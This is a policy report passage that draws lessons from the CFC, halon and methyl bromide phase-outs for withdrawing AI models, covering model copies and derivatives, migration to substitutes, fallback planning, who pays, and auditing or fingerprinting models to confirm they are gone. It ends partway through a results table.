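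The halon bank probably allowed governments to end halon production two years before CFC production, because hospitals, ships and airlines did not have to give up their fire protection on the same day. The bank also let aviation postpone a replacement for more than three decades. It doesn't explain the whole delay, since a new gas for aircraft has to pass strict fire tests without adding too much weight or poisoning anyone. But as long as airlines could buy recycled halon, the delay did not ground any aircraft.

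The American stockpile of methyl bromide is harder to justify than the halon bank. Halon users drew on the bank after production had stopped, whereas American growers had both a large stockpile and new production. Their stockpile therefore did little to bring the ban forward.

### What counts as a stock of AI

After a provider stops supplying an AI model, people may still have access to it in several ways.

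| What remains | Does it run down with use? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that the public has downloaded | No | Each holder |
| Models that others have made from it | No | Each holder |
| A copy on a deployer's own machines | No | The deployer |
| Prepaid access to a service | Yes | The provider |

Prepaid access is the closest equivalent to a chemical stockpile. Suppose the hospital that sorts 1,000 referrals a week has paid for a year's use, or 52,000 referrals, and the regulator ends new sales after 13 weeks. The hospital has 39,000 prepaid referrals left, enough for another 39 weeks. But if the provider shuts down the model, the hospital loses all 39,000 at once and has at most a claim to a refund.

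A regulator that lets customers use up prepaid access should allow only what they bought before it announced the withdrawal. Otherwise they could buy several years' worth in the last week before sales end. The 1986 baseline for CFCs prevented a similar rush. The regulator would also need to set a final date for using prepaid access, since some customers may have signed very long contracts.

A user of a hosted model has no stockpile without a contract or a copy. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 research papers that used models available only as a service from major providers. By June 2026, 7,067 of them had used at least one model that its provider had shut down. In 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official channel.

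Unlike a chemical stockpile, a model's weights are not used up by running it. A distributor that has 1,000 kilograms of methyl bromide and sells 200 a year will run out in five years. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model on 1,000 referrals a week will have sorted 260,000 referrals in that time and will still have the whole model. It can also give a copy to another hospital without losing its own.

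Weights can still lose their value as hardware breaks, medical knowledge changes, and users switch to better models. But someone who wants a model for a harmful task it already does well has little reason to upgrade, so obsolescence will probably end many ordinary uses before the most dangerous ones.

### Copies and descendants

Sites that host models can delist them, as Hugging Face sometimes does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, because they may not find another copy. Delisting does little against determined people if someone has already saved the model or uploaded it elsewhere. The developer also can't force people who have copies to install a safer version.

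People also build new models from old ones by fine-tuning them (training them further on their own data), merging them, or compressing them to run on cheaper computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights before such changes. That definition leaves out a distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's answers and need not contain any of its weights. An order that covered only derived models would therefore miss a distilled model, even if it had learned the same dangerous skill.

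*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped which models on Hugging Face were made from others. It identified 33,870 models that people had built on and found that 1,612 of them, about 5%, had been deleted. Models built on a deleted one can remain available. For most models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself, so the original's download count can greatly understate how far it has spread.

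Language models also have deep family trees. Only 55% were one step from the original, compared with more than 96% of image-processing models. An order that named a language model and its direct descendants could miss many models made from those descendants.

A safety regulator would particularly want to remove publicly available models that people have modified to strip out the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per model. Other users often make these copies, store them under separate accounts and publish them on other sites, so deleting the first upload removes only one of several sources.

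Just three accounts had published 52% of the known compressed copies, and Hugging Face could have taken all of these down in March 2026 by removing those accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. Removing the accounts would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

These studies count listings on public websites and don't show who is running the models. Many of the 1,612 deletions may have been unrelated to safety, since people also delete failed experiments. Still, the figures are strong evidence that removing an original model does not remove the models made from it.

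### Which stockpile rules carry over

The practice of declaring stockpiles carries over in part to AI systems. UNEP's *Reporting accounting framework for critical uses of methyl bromide* asks governments to report how much was on hand at the start of the year, how much was acquired, used, exported and destroyed, and how much was left at the end. The entries have to balance, so an inspector who finds an unexplained gap can ask where the gas went.

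A hospital could fill in a similar form for a withdrawn model, listing the copies it holds, makes, passes on and deletes. But if an employee secretly made an extra copy, the form would still balance because none of the official copies would be missing. A declaration shows who has admitted to holding the model and is responsible for it, but finding undeclared copies takes other methods. The duty to declare should apply to every organisation that holds the model, whether or not it wants an exemption, to avoid the gap that has hidden methyl bromide stocks.

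The form would also need the exact version of each model, which even published research often omits. In the papers that *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* examined, only 14% of mentions of hosted models gave the exact version. A deployer that has fine-tuned or compressed its copy should declare the new model as well and name the original.

Limits on use carry over better to AI, at least for organisations that obey the law. A regulator can allow a hospital to run its copy for triage until a certain date and forbid all other uses, much as EPA's label changes restricted both old and new methyl bromide. The limit has to apply to everyone who holds a copy. If only exempted users faced restrictions, as under the American stock allowances, a hospital that had never applied for an exemption would be freer to use its copy than one that had.

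The rule that users must exhaust existing stocks first makes no sense for model weights, because weights can't be used up. A regulator could instead require exempted deployers to use existing copies and forbid new downloads. This would rarely cause a shortage, and a hospital without a copy could get one from an approved holder with the regulator's permission. Distance would not be the problem it was for Californian growers, because an approved holder can send a model across the country in hours.

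Existing copies could also allow an early ban on new supply, as the halon bank did. A regulator could stop downloads on the day it finds a fault, and hospitals with their own copies would keep working. Halon users eventually have to find a replacement because the gas runs out, but hospitals could keep using a copied model indefinitely. The regulator therefore has to set an end date for use when it stops the supply.

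Destroying a banned gas requires special equipment, such as a plasma arc that breaks down more than 99.99% of it, but every tonne destroyed is gone for good. Deleting one copy of an AI model takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but deleting every copy is almost impossible, and any forgotten backup can restore the model in full. A destruction order can still work if the model has only ever existed on a few known machines. Once the public has downloaded the weights, an order can remove the model from law-abiding deployers while everyone else keeps a working copy.

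Deleting every official copy can also be a mistake, because investigators may need the model to find out why it failed and researchers may need it to check earlier results. Destroying halon for carbon credits leaves less of it to protect aircraft, but a single sealed copy of a model is enough for any number of approved investigations. The provider or an independent archive could keep that copy offline and record every use.

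## Substitutes, fallback and who pays

Each deployer of a withdrawn model has to move its work to something else by the regulator's end date. Most move too late, even when a provider retires a model for ordinary commercial reasons. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced models OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the provider's shutdown date. Of those late changes, 9% came within a week and 55% within three months.

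Some projects were idle, and only about 40% of the late changes repaired something that had failed, so a late change did not always mean a broken service. Public code also includes many hobby projects, which are probably less careful than a bank would be. But popular projects were as late as obscure ones, and the 85 projects that went through several retirements were no more punctual for the later ones than for the first.

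Longer notice seems to help. Developers were late in 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots. Six months was sometimes too short, since developers were late in 97% of moves away from one OpenAI model with 183 days' notice. A regulator that finds a dangerous fault can rarely allow a year, so deployers need to prepare before anyone orders a withdrawal.

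### Moving work to another model

A deployer starts by listing the workflows that use the old model. In 94% of the changes Kim studied, the model's name was in the program code and not just in a settings file. In 26%, developers had to change it in three or more files, so updating only the obvious one would have left the old model in the others.

The deployer then ranks the workflows by how long each would go without cover, which puts the hospital's rare-tumour plans ahead of its discharge letters. Replacement times vary widely. To switch models, a typical program that only sends a model written instructions needed six new lines of code, while one that used a fine-tuned model needed 693, because fine-tuning doesn't carry over.

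*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost. Verint rejected two that could not reliably produce the format the rest of the software needed, three that were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. None of the remaining five met every need, so Verint chose one for most of the work and another for requests that included files.

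The deployer tests a substitute by rerunning past cases and checking the answers. Companies often use another AI model to grade them because checking by hand is slow. On Verint's own test questions, its best automatic grader accepted an estimated 38% of the answers that people had judged wrong. The sample was small, so the true figure could be from 19% to 58%. Verint measured these errors by hand and allowed for them when it compared models. One run per case may also be too few. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next.

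A model can score better on average than its predecessor and still make new mistakes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
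|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so routine work would probably change less. But a hospital's new model could still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. If the old model sorts 910 of 1,000 past referrals correctly and the new one sorts 930, the new one may have corrected 60 mistakes and made 40 new ones. Doctors need to check those 40 before they accept the substitute, in case the most urgent patients are among them.

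The deployer may then have to adjust its prompts (the instructions it gives the model) and the software connected to the model. The entire drop in the last row of the table came from small formatting errors. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost exactly as well as GPT-5.5 when these errors were not counted. A person might not notice such an error, but it can stop a program that expects an exact format. Some new models also reject settings that the old model accepted.

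Rewriting prompts is not always worth the effort. Verint tried rewriting them by hand and with two automatic tools, and no version was clearly better than the original. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at Tursio, a software company, took a couple of months. A structured method, in which staff rewrote only the prompts that failed a test, cut that to a couple of weeks.

Before the final switch, the deployer runs both models on the same live work. Suppose they sort 1,000 referrals and disagree on 60. Staff should read those 60 and a sample of the other 940, where both models may have made the same mistake. If the old model is too dangerous to keep making decisions, staff can decide the cases themselves and use its answers only for comparison.

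Software may help choose which cases a person should read. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that a new model would get something wrong that the old one had got right. Low confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions, but on harder mathematics and code, a measure of how far the new model had moved from the old one was more often useful. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, which hosted services usually don't provide. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model. That would defeat the purpose of withdrawing the old model for safety, but a hospital could send those cases to a doctor instead.

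Staff need retraining on the new model even if they can still do the work unaided. Clerks who have learned that the old model misjudges heart complaints will double-check those, but the new model may be weaker on children's referrals. The 40 new mistakes from the rerun would make good training material.

Removing the old model can cause failures that nobody notices. In about 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's team checked by hand, the program had hidden the error when the model disappeared. One app for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A deployer can look for such problems by blocking the old model for an hour while staff watch each workflow.

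### When the substitute has the same fault

The easiest substitute is usually the provider's next model. In Kim's study, at least two-thirds of the developers who named a replacement stayed with the same provider, and only 8% switched to another. Staying makes sense when a model is merely old, but it is risky after a safety withdrawal because the provider may have used similar data and training methods for both models.

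A replacement model from another supplier may make the same mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some models are trained on other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

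Different models can also be vulnerable to the same misuse, as Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5 jailbreak on other companies' models suggested. A customer who switched to one of those models would have complied with the order without reducing the danger. Changing suppliers may not change the model, because some suppliers resell another company's.

A deployer can measure this overlap. Suppose the withdrawn model missed 30 of 100 urgent referrals that came as long letters, and the substitute misses 20 of the same 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would miss about six of the letters. If both miss 18, the substitute has largely the same fault, and using it to double-check another model of this kind would catch few mistakes.

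### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

The Montreal Protocol's Parties have had to restrict two generations of substitutes for CFCs. The first, HCFCs, still contain chlorine, but most of it never reaches the ozone layer. The second, HFCs, contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. A supermarket might have used all three in its freezers:

| Refrigerant | Ozone damage per tonne (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per tonne (carbon dioxide = 1) | Limit in developed countries |
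|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | Production ended in 1996 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | Production ended in 2020 |
| R-404A, a blend of HFCs | 0 | 3,922 | 85% cut in HFCs by 2036 |

HCFC-22 did 94.5% less damage to the ozone layer per tonne than CFC-12. R-404A, a blend of HFCs, did no damage to the ozone layer but caused more than twice as much warming per tonne as HCFC-22. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the Parties agreed to cut HFCs as well.

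The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew from the start that HCFCs, a substitute for CFCs, also damaged the ozone layer. They labelled HCFCs transitional in 1990 and two years later set a date for phasing them out in developed countries. The treaty did not at first limit HFCs, another substitute, because they do not deplete ozone. Their effect on the climate became a reason for limits only later.

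Developing countries now have to reduce both replacements, HCFCs and HFCs, at the same time. They must stop using HCFCs by 2030, apart from small allowances for uses such as servicing old equipment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). Most must also cut HFCs by 10% by 2029 and 30% by 2035. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The inhalers that replaced CFC products also contain HFCs, and TEAP is now studying propellants that cause less warming.

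The supermarket paid for new equipment or conversions more than once, but waiting for a perfect refrigerant would have been worse, because both replacements did less harm than CFC-12 on both measures. The hospital could likewise accept a substitute with a known but smaller fault, provided the regulator sets an end date for that model too. The hospital should also test the substitute for problems unrelated to the withdrawal, since a model that reads long letters reliably is a poor replacement if it reveals patients' records to other users.

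### Keeping a fallback ready

If no substitute is ready in time, the deployer needs a fallback. An older model from the same provider is the quickest to switch to, and Anthropic used one when Fable 5's new classifier blocked a request. But Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, so a fallback plan written the year before could have named a model that was no longer available.

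A second supplier protects a deployer against losing all of the first supplier's models at once. Developers can route requests through a program that makes switching between models easier. Only 3% of the changes in Kim's study involved code that already had such a program, and those changes came just as late as the others. A deployer still has to test the second model on its own work and repeat the tests when either model changes.

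Manual procedures avoid faults that AI models share, but staff have to rehearse them. The hospital could switch off its sorting model for one morning each month and count how many referrals the clerks complete. This would show whether they can still handle the 600 a week assumed in the earlier example. The practice would also help keep their skills from fading, a risk that the colonoscopy studies suggested but did not confirm.

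Suppose the hospital pays £8,000 a year for a standby contract on a second model and £12,000 a year to test it repeatedly. Without the second model, the 3,200 referrals that clerks could not sort by hand during the eight weeks of testing would have to wait. If a withdrawal happens once in ten years, the hospital spends £200,000 to prevent those delays, or £62.50 per referral. If one happens only once in 50 years, it spends £312.50 per referral. That may still be worth paying for urgent patients, but paying for a standby model to write marketing copy would not be.

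Using a second supplier also makes a leak of patients' records more likely. If each supplier has a 2% chance of a leak each year, using two raises the risk to almost 4%. The hospital is much less likely to lose both models at once than to lose one, but only if they don't share faults. It could reduce the risk of a leak by testing the standby model on invented or anonymised letters and sending it real ones only in an emergency. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, though it would then have to maintain and secure them.

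### Rules on exit plans and multiple suppliers

Financial firms in the EU already have to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers digital services in general, and these would normally include a hosted AI model. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service its clients receive.

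The firm must put its exit plan in writing, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud might name its old screening program as the fallback and run it on last month's payments to see how much fraud it misses.

Under DORA, before a firm signs a contract for a critical function, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on the same company elsewhere. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it need not have a second supplier. Even good fallback plans can overlap, like those of the hospitals that all counted on one another. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and show it to regulators on request, which could help regulators find such overlaps.

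As a last resort, DORA also lets authorities order financial firms to stop using all or part of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks. The exit plans should make such an order less disruptive, since firms must prepare them even if no one expects a withdrawal.

The US government adopted a policy on multiple suppliers on 5 June 2026, while the Pentagon was still replacing Claude. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency,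 calls this a hedge against any one company becoming a choke point.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as mission-critical work, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. But a contract with a second company does not by itself provide a fallback, and the public text doesn't require agencies to test a replacement for each workflow or rehearse a switch.

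Another clause could slow a safety withdrawal. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a military operation from a sudden cut-off like that of Fable 5. But if the provider discovers a serious fault, it can't switch off the model on its own authority and has to persuade the government to act.

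### Who paid to replace CFCs

Developing countries received both extra time and money. Their CFC ban took effect 14 years after the one in developed countries, and by then manufacturers elsewhere had tested and sold substitutes for years. But the delay let factories install more equipment that they would later have to replace. Allowances were based on consumption in 1995 to 1997, so a country that used more CFCs in those years got a larger allowance.

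The Multilateral Fund reduced the cost of switching. It gives grants for "agreed incremental costs", the treaty's term for the extra cost of complying. A factory can claim for new machinery it needs because of the ban, but not for an expansion it wanted anyway. The Fund limits how much it pays per kilogram of chemical replaced and excludes the share of a factory that belongs to owners in developed countries. Its governing committee has seven developing countries and seven others, according to the *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, an environmental policy institute.

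By 2025 governments had pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund has supported projects in 144 countries and reports that about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by ozone damage, have been phased out. That is roughly $7,600 a tonne, including spending on HFCs and administration. Developing countries ended CFC use on schedule in 2010. How much the Fund contributed is uncertain because substitutes had also improved, but without the Fund a small refrigerator factory would have had little reason to buy new machinery early.

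The Fund also contributed to the use of HCFCs by helping to pay for factories to convert to them from CFCs, and it later paid some of those factories to convert again. TEAP estimates that the Fund needs between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, about nine-tenths of it for replacing HCFCs and HFCs.

Governments sometimes provide less money than the experts recommend. According to the Multilateral Fund, its three-year budget stayed between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023, then rose to $965 million for 2024 to 2026. About $429 million of that was expected to carry over from the previous period, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. In November 2026 the Parties approved $695 million for the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). This is little more than half of TEAP's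 lowest estimate, although money carried over from earlier years may narrow the gap.

The United States made its own users pay. From January 1990 Congress taxed CFCs at a base rate per pound, multiplied by the chemical's ozone damage:

| Year | Base tax per pound |
|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | $1.37 |
| 1992 | $1.67 |
| 1993 | $3.35 |
| 1994 | $4.35 |
| 1995 | $5.35 |

After 1995 the rate rose by 45 cents a year. The tax also applied to stocks that companies held for sale or for use in manufacturing. A distributor with 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 on 1 January 1990 owed $13,700. If it still had 10,000 pounds at the start of 1993, it owed another $16,800, the difference between the old and new rates on that stock. Companies therefore couldn't avoid an increase by stocking up the month before.

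The tax gave users a reason to switch before the ban, and rewarded those who recycled, because recycled CFCs were exempt. American CFC use fell faster than the treaty required in the early 1990s, though companies also knew a ban was coming, so the fall was not all due to the tax. The revenue went to the Treasury, with none set aside for users who struggled to pay for a substitute. Patients had a similar problem when they had to buy more expensive inhalers.

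### Who would pay for an AI withdrawal

So far, providers' customers have borne most of the burden of switching. Fable 5 users had to rearrange their work, and defence contractors had to pay to remove Claude. Providers lose sales, but perhaps not many customers, since few developers in Kim's study changed suppliers after a retirement. A provider could therefore probably afford to give longer notice, or to continue restricted service for exempted hospitals for a few more months.

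If a model is withdrawn because of a fault the provider could have found, there is a good case for making the provider pay for refunds and some of its customers' moving costs. This would give the provider more reason to test its models before release, but also more reason to hide faults afterwards. Regular contributions from all providers to a common fund would weaken the incentive to hide faults, because admitting one would not leave a provider with a single large bill. However, careful companies would then pay for some of the careless ones' mistakes.

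The state has the strongest reason to pay when it orders a withdrawal for its own purposes, or when a public service can't afford to move. It could follow the Multilateral Fund's rule and pay only the extra costs of switching. Suppose the hospital spends £60,000 on testing, software and training. It had already planned a £15,000 upgrade that it no longer needs, and the new model saves it £5,000 in fees. The state would pay the remaining £40,000, perhaps half when the hospital submits its plan and half once it has shut off the old model.

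Deployers should still pay for their own fallbacks where they can. If the state covered every emergency cost, a hospital that had spent £20,000 a year on a standby model would be worse off than one that had done nothing. A fixed grant for each essential workflow would avoid this, since a hospital that had prepared could keep any money it didn't need.

A rising charge on each request could encourage deployers to leave a hosted model early. For copies on deployers' own machines, the nearest equivalent to the tax on stocks would be a yearly fee for every organisation that still runs one. Such charges suit a bank that is slow to replace a working fraud filter. They would do little good at a hospital that has no substitute yet and needs the money to test one.

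## Checking that the system is gone

If the state pays half of a hospital's cost of switching from an old model only after the hospital has shut that model off, somebody has to check that it is off. The hospital's own word is weak evidence, because the hospital may not know every program that still uses the model and would lose money by reporting one.

A regulator has four things to check:

1. The provider has stopped supplying the model, both directly and through resellers.
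2. Deployers have stopped using it, including on their own machines.
3. No other product contains the model or sends requests to it without the user's knowledge.
4. Exempted deployers keep to the amount, purpose and period that the regulator allowed.

Official figures on CFCs missed large quantities at least twice, once because of smuggling and once because of secret production.

### CFC smuggling in the 1990s

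The United States banned the production and import of new CFCs from January 1996, but about 80 million American vehicles still had air conditioners that needed them. Converting one could cost up to $300, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. Factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs until 2010, so smugglers could buy the gas abroad for as little as $2 a pound and sell it for up to ten times as much.

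The tax that encouraged Americans to give up CFCs also made smuggling more profitable. In 1995 it added $160.50 to the price of a 30-pound cylinder, and a smuggler who evaded it could keep that money or use it to undercut honest sellers. The Justice Department's *MIAMI GRAND JURY INDICTS SMUGGLERS OF OZONE-DEPLETING CFCs* announced the first charges for smuggling under the Clean Air Act, over 100 tons of CFC-12. It linked the black market to the tax and the shrinking legal supply.

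Traders imported much of the gas under legal labels. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a briefing by a campaign group that has investigated the trade since the 1990s, describes a Florida shipping company that brought in more than 3,000 tonnes and falsely declared that it had sent it on to other countries. Its manager was sentenced to five years in prison. Other traders passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which the treaty did not restrict.

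Nobody knows exactly how much CFC-12 smugglers brought into the United States. American authorities estimated 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes for 1994 and 1995 together, and at least 20 million pounds (about 9,100 tonnes) for 1996. From 1994 to the start of 1997 they seized 1.5 million pounds (680 tonnes). Even on the lowest estimates, that was only about 4% of the smuggled gas.

Enforcement strengthened after 1995, when customs, the FBI, EPA and the Justice Department formed a joint task force. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted, and courts imposed $40 million in fines. The Parties agreed in 1997 to require licences for imports and exports, ten years after governments signed the treaty. The Environmental Investigation Agency believes the American prosecutions were an effective deterrent, but smugglers later turned to developing countries as those countries'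 own limits took effect.

Two of the agency's cases show how investigators can check a declaration against other evidence. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes of CFCs between early 1999 and mid-2000 but used only about 50 tonnes a year. Traders were carrying the gas across the border into India. In the other case, a Belgian buyer became suspicious of "recycled" gas in cylinders with Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities, so the gas could not have been recycled.

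Legal production of CFCs made illegal CFCs harder to recognise. The campaign group Ozone Action argued that if all production stopped, any CFCs inspectors found would be illegal, the Roanoke Times reported. A regulator could make banned use of a hosted AI model almost as easy to recognise by having the provider close every ordinary account and open a separate one for each exempted workflow. Any request from another account would then be a breach. A hospital with an exemption for triage could still use its triage account to write marketing copy, so an inspector would have to read a sample of the requests.

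### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly in insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and the ban covered every country by 2010. Emissions should then have fallen steadily as old foam released its remaining CFC-11.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen instead. The scientists measured the gas in air from remote places and calculated how much was being emitted. Natural processes destroy roughly one part in 57.5 of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If the air holds 5.75 million tonnes, it loses 100,000 tonnes in a year. A fall of only 46,000 tonnes in the total would then mean that new emissions had added 54,000, and a fall of only 33,000 would mean that they had added 67,000.

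Montzka and colleagues calculated those emissions with more detailed models. They found 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, so annual emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

They then considered other explanations. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012. Changes in air circulation might account for at most half of the apparent increase. Old foam was an unlikely source because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

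*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using measurements from South Korea and Japan. Stations there are close enough to industrial areas to detect separate plumes of pollution, and scientists can use weather models to trace where each plume came from. A later review for the Parties, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), put the increase from eastern China at about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 60% of the global rise, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 100%.

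The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. However, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

In 2019, the year after the discovery became public, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes to roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China again accounted for about 60% of the change. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that unreported production had caused 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of extra emissions in all, enough to delay the ozone layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years. CIRES, an American research institute, called the episode the treaty's first known substantive violation.

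Government reports could not have revealed the violation, because the producers had not disclosed their output. The air samples required no cooperation from the producers or their government. They also gave other countries a reason to believe that the problem had been dealt with, since stations outside China's control measured the fall in emissions.

Air sampling has limits too. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the public did not learn of it until 2018. Few regions have stations close enough to trace a source. Emissions of HCFC-141b, another controlled gas, rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year after 2017 even though reported production fell. The regions with adequate monitoring accounted for only around 30% of the global total, so *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* could not identify where the increase came from.

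### Records, declarations and audits

A regulator withdrawing an AI model has to combine several kinds of evidence, starting with the provider's access logs. For a hosted model, these can record which account sent each request, when, and to which model. They can show that ordinary customers no longer receive answers and that an exempted customer stays within its limit. If the hospital may sort 400 referrals a week and each takes one request, 650 requests in a week need an explanation.

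Access logs do not cover copies on other people's machines, and they may not identify the real user of a hosted model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Such resellers use their own accounts, so the provider's logs show the reseller, not its customers. The provider also controls these logs, so an outsider should send test requests to confirm that the model no longer responds.

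A software inventory that lists models shows an inspector where a deployer believes it uses them. Searching program code can supply much of the inventory, since most programs in Kim's study named the model in their code. But a search won't find a chatbot that an employee uses privately or a model inside a supplier's product. The inventory's entries also need permanent reference numbers, which US agencies' inventories lack.

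The supplier may be the only one who knows what its product contains, so a deployer has to ask it for a declaration. A signed declaration makes the supplier answerable if the declaration is false, but it proves little by itself, because the supplier may be mistaken, as the Pentagon's contractors could be about Claude, or its own supplier may have misled it.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) documented a company whose claim about its model conflicted with the evidence. The company said it was selling access to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick through the marketplace OpenRouter, but when asked its name, the model usually answered that it was Google's Gemma 4. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and each family of models divides text differently. Three test messages came to 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which matched Gemma 4's counts exactly. Llama 4 Maverick would have counted 15, 40 and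 21. The company replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the counts. OpenRouter confirmed the counts from its own records of the requests, and the service disappeared from the marketplace within a week of Parikh's report.

Network records show which outside addresses a deployer's computers contact, so they can reveal a forgotten program that still calls the provider every night. They usually can't show which model the program calls, because the traffic is encrypted and several models may share an address. They also miss copies that run inside the building, staff who use their own phones, and people who disguise their connection, as some Italians did during the ChatGPT ban.

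An audit can combine these records. Inspectors compare the inventory with the machines, search for copies of the weights and block the model to see whether anything stops working. Their findings cover only the machines they were shown, as they were on the day of the inspection.

Auditing every deployer would be slow, so a regulator would probably audit a random sample. Suppose it audits 50 of 1,000 deployers and finds the model at none of them. Even if the inspectors never overlook a copy, the regulator could conclude with the usual 95% confidence only that fewer than 60 of the 1,000 deployers, or 6%, are running the model. After 300 clean audits, it could conclude that fewer than 1% are.

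The accuracy of logs, inventories and declarations depends on who keeps them, so one organisation's error rate is weak evidence of another's. Researchers can measure the accuracy of a test that identifies a model from its answers, because they can try it on models they already know.

### Identifying a model from its answers

AI models have habits. Asked to name a smell in one word, most might say "lavender" while one keeps saying "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Parikh put 96 such questions to 94 models, eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, his method asks it the same questions and calculates how likely each known model would be to give those answers:

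probability of an answer = (times the model gave it + 0.1) ÷ (times asked + 0.1 × number of possible answers)

Suppose there are 20 possible answers, and model A said "petrichor" six times out of eight while model B never did. The probability of that answer is 61% for A (6.1 ÷ 10) and 1% for B (0.1 ÷ 10), so a single "petrichor" makes A 61 times as likely as B. The method multiplies the probabilities for all the questions and chooses the model with the highest result.

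In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used similar questions in four languages, such as asking for a random number, mainly to test whether a service runs the model it claims to run. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise model families from token counts alone.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh | Pick the right one of 94 models from 40 answers | 92.5% correct |
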